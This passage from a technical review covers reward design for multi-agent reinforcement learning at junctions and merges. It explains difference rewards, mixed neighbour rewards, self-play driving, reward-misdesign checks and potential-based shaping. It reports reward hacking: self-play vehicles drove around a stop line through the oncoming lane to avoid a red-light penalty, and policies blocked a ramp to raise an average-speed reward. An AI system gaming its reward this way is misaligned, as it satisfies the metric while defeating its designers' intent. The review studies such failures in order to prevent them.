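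|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own speed | 2/3 | 44% | 11% | 3.33 m/s |
| The average speed, or its own with a penalty of 7.2 | 5/12 | 17% | 34% | 4.08 m/s |
| The other's speed, or its own with a penalty of 36 | 1/6 | 3% | 69% | 3.33 m/s |

All three averages are far below the 7 metres per second that the vehicles would reach if exactly one of them went every time. No reward can raise the average to that level while the vehicles are indistinguishable, because if each independently decides to go with the same probability, sometimes both will go or both will wait. The vehicles need a difference that both can observe, such as which has waited longer, or a message from one to the other.

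Once two vehicles follow a rule such as "the longer-waiting vehicle goes", even individual rewards give neither a reason to break it. The vehicle that should yield would get 0 instead of 4 if it went, and the vehicle that should go would get 2 instead of 10 if it yielded.

### Credit assignment and difference rewards

A shared reward becomes harder to learn from as the number of vehicles grows. Suppose 40 vehicles receive their average speed as a reward, and one of them raises its own speed from 4 to 10 by choosing Go. The average rises by 6/40 = 0.15. If the other 39 speeds vary independently with a standard deviation of 4, their variation alone gives the average a standard deviation of about 0.62. The vehicle would need about 140 tries of each action before the difference exceeded two standard errors. With ten vehicles, it would need about 30.

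Shared rewards create what researchers call the credit assignment problem. Moghaddasi (2026) writes in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that an agent receives the same shared reward whether its action was useful, redundant or had no effect.

A difference reward addresses the problem by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) gives the formula

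Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G(z) is the group's score and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score without agent i's contribution. The agent's current action doesn't affect the second term, so any action that raises Dᵢ also raises the group's score. Much of the noise from the other agents appears in both terms and cancels out.

In the two-vehicle game, let G be the sum of the speeds, and let a vehicle's difference reward be G minus the value G would have if that vehicle chose Yield. The reward for Go is 14 − 4 = 10 if the other vehicle yields and 0 − 14 = −14 if it goes. The reward for Yield is always 0. If the other vehicle goes with probability p, the two actions have equal expected rewards when 10(1 − p) = 14p, or p = 5/12. The difference reward therefore reaches the shared optimum without a hand-tuned penalty.

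The drawback is that the second term is hard to compute. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), the designer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. With 30 robot vehicles, the simulator must compute 30 extra versions of every step, or 60,000 in one of Yan and Wu's 2,000-step episodes. A departure reward responds about 16 steps late on their roads, so each extra version would have to run for about 16 steps, and the total would approach a million extra steps per episode.

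*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* also warns that the choice of the default action, which replaces the agent's real one, can be problematic. In gridlock, for example, replacing a trapped car's Go with Stop changes nothing, so its difference reward is zero. If the comparison instead removes the car from the road, the others can clear the junction, and the reward is negative for as long as the jam lasts.

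Moghaddasi tested difference rewards on simulated wildfires, where eight crews and aircraft try to contain a fire, changing only the reward and keeping the learning algorithm the same. With a shared reward, the burn score, a measure of how long the map's cells burn, was 26.6%. Difference rewards lowered it to 20.9% and gave the lower score in all eight pairs of runs. They also did better every time than a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, so giving each agent its own reward isn't enough if that reward measures the wrong thing.

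An alternative that takes less computation is to train a critic to estimate each action's contribution. In the wildfire study, this did no better than the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's total score well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying the fire. The result may differ on a road with dozens of vehicles, but it suggests that a critic should not be judged only by how well it predicts the total.

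A designer can also avoid the problem by using a single controller. Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for a three-way junction. Every second, it chooses one of four sets of priority streams and tells the automated vehicles in those streams to stop for drivers who would otherwise have to wait. Each vehicle that gets through adds a × travel time + b to the reward. Unlike a plain count of departures, this gives more weight to vehicles that have waited a long time on a side road.

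This payment can favour holding vehicles back, as can the local term in the 2023 Colorado reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, it is better to release a newly arrived vehicle at once than a second later only if b is more than 99 times a. Yan and colleagues chose their weights with early release in mind.

### Mixing a vehicle's own reward with its neighbours'

Between individual and shared rewards lies a mixture of the two. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, give each vehicle

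cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward within 10 metres

The vehicle counts only its own reward when the angle φ is 0° and only the neighbourhood average when φ is 90°. An angle of 45° weights the two equally, which would give the shared optimum in the two-vehicle game. A vehicle's own reward is its progress towards its destination, plus a bonus for arriving or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

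The algorithm learns φ during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. Training alternates between improving the vehicles' driving for the current mixture and shifting the mean and spread of φ in the direction that raises the total reward of all vehicles. The mean started at zero and gradually rose, so the vehicles came to give their neighbours more weight.

Peng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings that started with 10 to 40 vehicles. The learned policy controlled every vehicle. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations.

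| Setting | Own reward only | Neighbourhood only | Learned mixture | Average of all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 65.7 | 73.7 | 0 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 57.3 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 | 0 |

The mixture helped most at the intersection without signals, where vehicles most often have to settle who goes first. With purely individual rewards, the vehicles rushed into the middle and blocked one another, much as the game predicts.

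Giving weight to neighbours' rewards may not have produced the whole gain. In another test, Peng and colleagues drew φ from a fixed, narrow range around zero, so that neighbours' rewards had no weight on average. Success at the intersection was still 70.2%, which preserved about half of the improvement. At the tollgate, the same change lowered success to 60.5%, far below the result for individual rewards. These large differences suggest that other parts of the training procedure matter too.

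The zeros in the last column are striking because Yan and Wu's vehicles learned well from a single outflow count. Peng and colleagues explain that training can hardly connect one vehicle's behaviour with the average reward of all vehicles. The results probably differ because Peng and colleagues' vehicles also had to learn to steer, while Yan and Wu's drove along fixed lanes and chose only among three accelerations. A vehicle that drifts off the road mostly harms itself, which barely changes an average over 30 vehicles. The formula for the neighbourhood, taken literally, includes the vehicle itself, which may be why vehicles still learned to drive with that reward in most settings.

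The 10-metre radius limits what the mixture can achieve in a queue. It covers roughly the vehicle ahead and the one behind, so a driver 40 metres back on the conflicting road has no weight in the decision and benefits only if the adjustment of φ happens to favour yielding in general.

The policy trained on the mixture also coped better with unfamiliar drivers at the intersection. When Peng and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the vehicles there with rule-based ones, its success rate was 82.1%, compared with 54.4% for the policy trained on individual rewards. In the parking lot, however, the same replacement cut its success rate to 38.5%, below the 49.7% for the policy trained on individual rewards.

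### Individual rewards at very large scale

The most successful system with many learning vehicles uses only individual rewards. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in the Gigaflow simulator, with up to 150 vehicles on each map. In self-play, the same policy controls every vehicle, so it learns by driving among copies of itself. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

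Each vehicle earns rewards for reaching waypoints and its destination, keeping to its lane and moving forward. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light, and it loses a small amount at every time step. The simulator draws most of the weights on these rewards and penalties at random for each vehicle, and the vehicle observes its own weights but not those of others. The roads therefore contain cautious and reckless drivers, and two vehicles in mirror-image positions often have different incentives to go or yield.

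Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the reward for speed sped up early learning and helped the policy avoid gridlock. They also switched off the time penalty while a vehicle stood still, to encourage waiting at junctions. With individual rewards, penalizing waiting can increase gridlock. In the two-vehicle game, if a vehicle lost one point for yielding, the probability of Go would rise from 2/3 to 3/4 and the vehicles would lock 56% of the time instead of 44%.

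The vehicles needed a lot of training to learn to coordinate. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After about 3 million kilometres of training, vehicles in the left-hand lane still couldn't merge reliably, but after 90 million all of them could. A harder test, in which three streams merged without signals, took the full 1.6 billion kilometres.

In a long simulation with every vehicle set to drive safely, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. Every vehicle ran the same policy, so this figure doesn't show how it would perform among vehicles it doesn't control. On CARLA, a public benchmark with scripted traffic, gridlocks caused by the scripted vehicles made up a third of the policy's recorded infractions.

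In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks a tenth of the size and far less training. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. Moving forward for five seconds adds 0.0125. A collision subtracts C(1 + 0.1 × speed), where C is random between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a careful vehicle with C = 1 therefore loses 2 points, the reward for eight waypoints, while a vehicle with C = 0.1 loses 0.2, less than the reward for one.

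Vehicles with a C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. The other vehicle's penalty made little difference. A high individual penalty therefore makes a vehicle careful but doesn't protect it from a reckless one, whose reward doesn't include the damage to others.

The policy also learned conventions that differ from traffic law. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the main-road vehicle gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the vehicles changed the outcome in only one case, so the vehicles were not using right of way to decide who went first.

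Conventions learned in self-play can fail when a vehicle meets others that don't share them. On CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while a scripted vehicle was coming the other way. Both braked, and neither moved again. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) addresses this weakness by adding a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play, so that the vehicles settle on conventions that people also use.

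Sisask and colleagues also found a case of reward hacking that didn't involve other vehicles. The penalty for running a red light applied only when a vehicle crossed the stop line, which spanned just the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the vehicle drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

### Seven vehicle terms and one traffic term

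In October 2026, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, combined individual and shared rewards at a junction without signals. Half of the 90 vehicles are automated, and the simulated human drivers are hesitant, normal or aggressive in equal numbers. The first vehicle in each lane, if it is automated and within 55 metres of the stop line, chooses Stop or Go ten times a second. At most 12 vehicles therefore decide at once, which keeps credit assignment manageable. The reward has eight terms:

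| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Passage | Rewards a vehicle for clearing the junction, less so after a long wait |
| Progress | Rewards movement towards the stop line |
| Delay | Penalises waiting, new stops, slow driving and blocking near the line |
| Yielding | Rewards giving way to a longer conflicting queue |
| Arbitration | Rewards a Go that the safety rules accept and penalises one they overrule |
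| Risk | Penalises a Go that would overlap with a conflicting movement |
| Collision | Penalises a crash involving the vehicle |
| Traffic (shared) | Rewards vehicles cleared and penalises vehicles queuing |

The yielding term is a hand-designed way to credit a vehicle for time it saves others, which a difference reward would do automatically. Only the shared term covers human drivers and automated vehicles further back in the queue. Fan, Yuan and colleagues describe the terms in words without giving their weights, so it is hard to judge when one would outweigh another.

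The vehicles also have the two aids needed in the game, since they send one another their intended choices and a priority score breaks ties. Waiting time makes up 40% of the score's weight, the number of vehicles on the approach 30%, and conflicting demand and distance from the line the rest. If the rules have rejected every Go and the queues persist, a further check can let one safe vehicle through, so that the vehicles don't keep yielding to one another forever.

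The table shows results from 45 test runs of up to ten minutes. Crossing times cover only the vehicles that got through.

| Method | Got through | Involved in collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.5% | 0.10% | 35.3 s |
| Without exchanging intentions | 90.8% | 1.22% | 35.9 s |
| Same reward, simpler network, no intent modules | 74.6% | 3.89% | 31.1 s |
| Always Go | 70.0% | 6.56% | 30.4 s |
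| Wang and colleagues' controller, retrained | 92.6% | 0.00% | 52.9 s |
| Rule based on gaps between arrival times | 100% | 0.20% | 97.5 s |

In the third row, the vehicles had all eight reward terms but not the graph network or the intent modules. They did only slightly better than a fleet that always chooses Go, and about 23 of the 90 still hadn't got through after ten minutes. A detailed reward was clearly not enough for coordination. Removing only the exchange of intentions worsened the result by about seven percentage points, so communication explains part of the gap. The richer network and the predictions of human behaviour probably explain much of the rest.

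None of the tests removed a reward term, so they can't show whether the yielding term or the shared traffic term made a difference. Besides the reward, the safety rules shaped what the vehicles learned, because early in training the algorithm pushed them to imitate the choices the rules recommended. Even at the end, the rules changed 20–25% of the vehicles' intentions.

The collision rates are based on few events. The 45 runs contained 4,050 vehicles, so 0.10% is about four vehicles, perhaps in only two crashes, and the difference from the zero rate for Wang and colleagues' controller means little. In a stress test with mostly aggressive drivers who braked, accelerated or changed lanes without warning, every vehicle got through, but 8.42% were involved in collisions. Rewards and messages among automated vehicles cannot make such drivers predictable.

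### When joint training helps

Training many vehicles together is worthwhile only when their decisions strongly affect one another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) studied warehouse robots, which can block one another in a circle as cars do at a junction. Learned policies outperformed rule-based methods in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained centrally and then acted independently. In simple or spacious layouts, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing power.

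Joint training may add little for ordinary driving. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained as the only learning vehicle in traffic with self-play policies, which also controlled up to ten other vehicles during training. Average performance on six driving tests was similar, although the self-play policies had trained for twice as many updates. These tests measure how well one vehicle drives, so a policy would not score higher for shortening other people's waits.

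## Checking a reward before training with it

At the roundabout, Jang and colleagues discovered the fault in their speed reward only when a trained policy blocked an entrance. A designer can find some faults before training by calculating the reward for a few imagined drives. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and applied them to 19 published studies of self-driving vehicles.

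### Eight checks

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. Knox and colleagues examined rewards for individual cars, and the last column of the table applies their checks to rewards for junctions and merges.

| Check | What the designer asks | Example from junctions and merges |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward prescribe how to drive instead of measuring results? | A bonus for yielding |
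| Preference order | Does a clearly worse drive score higher than a better one? | Blocking the ramp scores higher than merging |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes would the reward accept? | Six extra departures outweigh one crash |
| Learnable loophole | Do trained policies have a bad habit that the reward encourages? | Driving around the stop line at a red light |
| Missing attribute | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | Cars waiting outside the network |
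| Redundant attribute | Does the reward count the same thing twice? | Two penalties for one stopped car at the roundabout |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agents behaved? | Penalties added after a policy blocked the entrance |
| Incomplete description | Are the weights, time limits or discount factor missing? | Eight reward terms published without weights |

Only the loophole check needs a trained policy. The preference check would have revealed the flaw in the speed reward at the merge before any training, because comparing a blocked ramp with a proper merge takes only two divisions.

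The published rewards did badly. Of the 19 studies, 13 used reward shaping, such as penalties for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues looked more closely at ten studies and could calculate scores for nine, of which seven had rewards that scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that stays parked. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and situations used to tune it.

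### The crash risk a reward accepts

The two remaining rewards score parking higher than a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but they may still score driving higher when the risk of a crash is high. Knox and colleagues find the limit by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same.

One of the two, from Isele and colleagues, is for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a crash. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and compare three outcomes:

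- A successful crossing scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- Staying parked until the 20-second time limit scores −1.

If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, or p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835.

The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. On a path of about 20 metres, that is one crash every 110 metres. The other reward favours driving even at about one crash per kilometre, which is about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

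The time limit also affects the result. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when obstacles hid part of the intersection. If crossing still took four seconds, parking until time ran out would score −3, and crossing would score at least as well even if 35% of attempts ended in a crash. A longer limit raises this break-even crash rate because a parked car accumulates a larger penalty. With the 20-second limit, lowering the break-even rate to one crash in 100,000 crossings would take a crash penalty of about 180,000 points.

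One objection is that a penalty this large would teach an inexperienced policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that gradually rises to its full value. They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers don't have to make up their own way to weigh delay against injury. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

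The same reasoning applies to Yan and Wu's reward, which subtracts five points per collision from the number of departures. If a more aggressive policy raised departures from 1,000 to 1,100 an hour, even with the delays from crashes, it would score higher as long as it caused fewer than 20 crashes an hour.

These checks work only if the designer thinks of the right drives to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in complex traffic. It suggests starting with programs that search for critical traffic situations.

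### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add shaping terms because the true objective gives too little feedback. Under certain conditions, one kind of shaping can't change which policy is best. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the situation changes from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor used in training.

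Suppose situation A has a potential of 0, B has a potential of 10, and γ is 0.99. Moving from A to B earns 9.9 points. Moving back loses 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9.9 because the move happens one step later. A vehicle therefore gains nothing by going back and forth, whereas a plain bonus for reaching B would reward every round trip.

The same cancellation happens over a whole run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

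Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first affects the total. Because all policies start from the same situation, their totals shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a single agent in 1999.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. With many learners, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping shifts an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it follows. A change of policy that brought no gain before shaping still brings none, so the equilibria stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic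 Games* (2014) adds a converse. For any shaping term that isn't potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

But shaping can influence which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 points if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate in 72 of 100 repetitions. Potentials that favoured coordination raised this to all 100, while potentials that favoured a mismatch reduced it to zero, with the agents settling on the safe branch instead.

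The agents never settled on the mismatch under either potential, because it isn't an equilibrium. They did learn it when Devlin and Kudenko gave plain bonuses for reaching each situation instead, with the largest for the mismatch. A badly chosen potential could therefore leave vehicles at a junction with a poor convention for taking turns, but it couldn't create a new equilibrium.

The guarantee requires the potential to depend on the situation and not on what other agents do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that rewarding one agent for another's success changes the game. In the two-vehicle game, sharing the reward lowered the probability of Go from 2/3 to 5/12. That change was intentional, but a shared reward therefore can't be treated as harmless shaping.

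### Which congestion terms have this form

If the potential is the negative of the queue length, the shaping term is the queue before a decision minus γ times the queue after it. The usual reward for a shrinking queue, as Cabrejas Egea and colleagues define it, is the previous total queue minus the current one, without γ. Leaving out γ adds a penalty of (1 − γ) times the queue after the decision, as it did for the change in waiting time at traffic signals.

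With γ = 0.99, the change in queue is therefore a harmless shaping term minus 1% of the queue length. If the change in queue is the whole reward, only this 1% term distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Putting γ back into the reward would make every policy score the same, so the agents would have nothing to learn from.

*Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) uses the change in cumulative waiting time, which works the same way. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of multi-agent training, has the same mismatch, with a factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for most of the learning. The effect was negligible in that study, but with a queue of 40 cars the leftover penalty would be 5% of 40, or two points per step.

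Outflow also comes close to this form. The number of vehicles leaving equals the number entering plus the drop in the number present. If the policy can't influence how many enter, rewarding outflow over an endless run amounts to penalising the number of vehicles present, which adds up over time to total travel time. This supports the view that the main weakness of an outflow reward in such a network is that it arrives late.

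| Term | Potential-based? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Queue before − γ × queue after | Yes | The potential is minus the queue length |
| Queue before − queue after | Nearly | Leaves a small penalty on queue length |
| Outflow | Nearly, if the inflow is fixed | Leaves a small penalty on vehicles present |
| Average speed | No | Pays again every second for the same situation |
| Variance of the queues | No | Charges again every second for the same situation |
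| Waiting time and conflict penalty | No | Stop and a refused Go lead to the same situation but earn different rewards |

The potential at the end of a run needs care, because a run that stops after T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) in the total. Knox and colleagues examined a reward for the driving simulator CARLA that gives one point for each metre of progress. Apart from discounting, this is a shaping term whose potential is minus the remaining distance. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway keeps about 500 points, while a parked car has none. If the designer set the potential to zero at the end of every run, however it ended, both cars would get the same total from the progress term.

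Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under a reward, so it can't make a bad policy optimal, but it also can't fix a reward that already favors one. If blocking the ramp is the best policy under an average-speed reward, it remains the best after shaping.

### Recording how a reward changes

Some faults appear only when a system is in use. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that designers keep updating after deployment. It records what the system optimises, which alternatives the designers considered, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove those expectations wrong. Unlike existing documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time, a Reward Report tracks how the system and its surroundings affect each other.

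Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent drivers along a shortcut through suburban streets. The route was quick for a few cars but became congested as more drivers followed the advice. A test before release would miss this unless it simulated many drivers using the app at once.

Their sample reports include a hypothetical one for traffic control, based on the project behind Flow, the software used at the roundabout and the merge. In a report for a motorway merge, the designers might write that they chose average speed as the reward because they expected ramp queues to stay short, and that waits above two minutes would count against this choice. If drivers later waited five minutes, the operator would record this, along with the change to the reward and the reason for it.

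Such a record would also help researchers. It could have shown, for example, which problem Wang and colleagues were trying to solve when they simplified the Colorado reward. But preventing a failure still requires someone to measure the waits on the ramp and act on them.

### Learning a reward from imagined traffic

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) presents EARS, a two-stage method for building a reward without running a simulator or collecting driving data.

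In the first, two copies of the language model Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. They agree on a few measurable features, such as speed or harsh braking, write a small program to calculate each one, and estimate the range of each feature's total over a run.

In the second stage, EARS generates artificial runs by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. It selects pairs of runs that differ in at most two features, favouring pairs that the weightings still under consideration rank differently. A person, a language model or a known reward is then used to choose the better run in each pair. EARS uses these choices to calculate a weight for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features.

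The traffic task is again the merge from Pan and colleagues' work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to recover two known rewards. One is the average speed of all vehicles. The other combines closeness to a target speed with penalties for short gaps and strong acceleration, and is zero if there is a collision.

They ranked 500 simulated runs by the known reward and again by the learned one, then scored how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The table compares EARS, in which Gemini chose the better runs, with asking Gemini to write the reward itself. Both methods received the same description of the goal, and each figure is the average of three attempts.

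| Known reward | Description | Gemini writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed | Very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Realistic | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Both methods recovered average speed almost perfectly but largely failed on the mixed reward. A score of 0.20 means that 60% of pairs were in the right order, and guessing would get 50%. EARS did much better in the insulin simulator, where it scored 0.85 on one goal with a realistic description and the direct approach scored 0.27.

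A high score shows that the method reproduced the known reward, but that reward may itself be faulty, as average speed is at this merge. In the realistic description given to Gemini, a vehicle may "wait a moment on the ramp" to prevent a jam, but rewarding average speed doesn't limit how long it waits.

The mixed reward fails the preference check that Knox, a co-author of both papers, proposed five years earlier. A 300-step run in which all vehicles drive smoothly at the target speed with safe gaps and then crash after 150 steps scores 150, while a run in which they all stand still throughout scores 0.

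The ranking score can also hide a single exploit. Suppose a learned reward orders 499 of the 500 runs correctly but puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.992. A policy trained on this reward might learn to reproduce that worst run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no policies on the learned rewards because training was too expensive, so it isn't known how such policies would drive.

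The imagined pairs could still be a useful check. A designer could ask road users whether they prefer an average speed of 23.8 metres per second with one car stuck on the ramp for five minutes, or 22 metres per second with nobody stuck. The check works only if the longest wait is one of the features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can sensibly judge imagined runs that could never happen on a real road.

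### Five questions for four rewards

Some simple questions can reveal many faults in congestion rewards before training. The table applies five such questions to four rewards: Yan and Wu's outflow, the average speed of vehicles in the network, the 2024 Colorado reward, and the plain change in queue. An asterisk marks an answer reasoned from the reward's formula, and the other answers come from experiments or published definitions.

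A reward based on the change in queue length has two weaknesses. If 40 cars gradually fill the approaches to a locked junction, the reward totals −40 while the queue grows, then returns to zero per step, the same as in smoothly flowing traffic. The reward also gives a point when a car drives into the locked junction, because the car has left the queue.

| Question | Outflow | Average speed | Waiting time with conflict penalty | Change in queue |
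|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fall when a junction locks? | Yes, eventually* | Yes | Yes for Stop; for Go, only through the conflict penalty* | Yes, but it recovers when the queue stops growing* |
| How soon? | After about 8 s with a 100 m exit road, 38 s with 500 m* | Within seconds* | Within a second or so* | As soon as more cars join the queue* |
| Does it count vehicles outside the control zone? | Only when they leave the network | Yes, except those waiting to enter the network | No | Only on the stretch of road where queues are measured* |
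| Can blocking one stream raise it? | Yes, if the other streams gain more departures than the blocked one loses* | Yes, as at the roundabout and the merge | Not for the vehicle that stops, but vehicles in other streams lose nothing* | Yes, if the other queues shrink by more than the blocked one grows* |
| Can a long wait make a conflict worthwhile? | No, because waits don't count* | No, but a conflict costs nothing once all traffic has stopped* | Yes, in a single step once the average wait exceeds 100 s* | No, but any entry earns a point however short the wait* |
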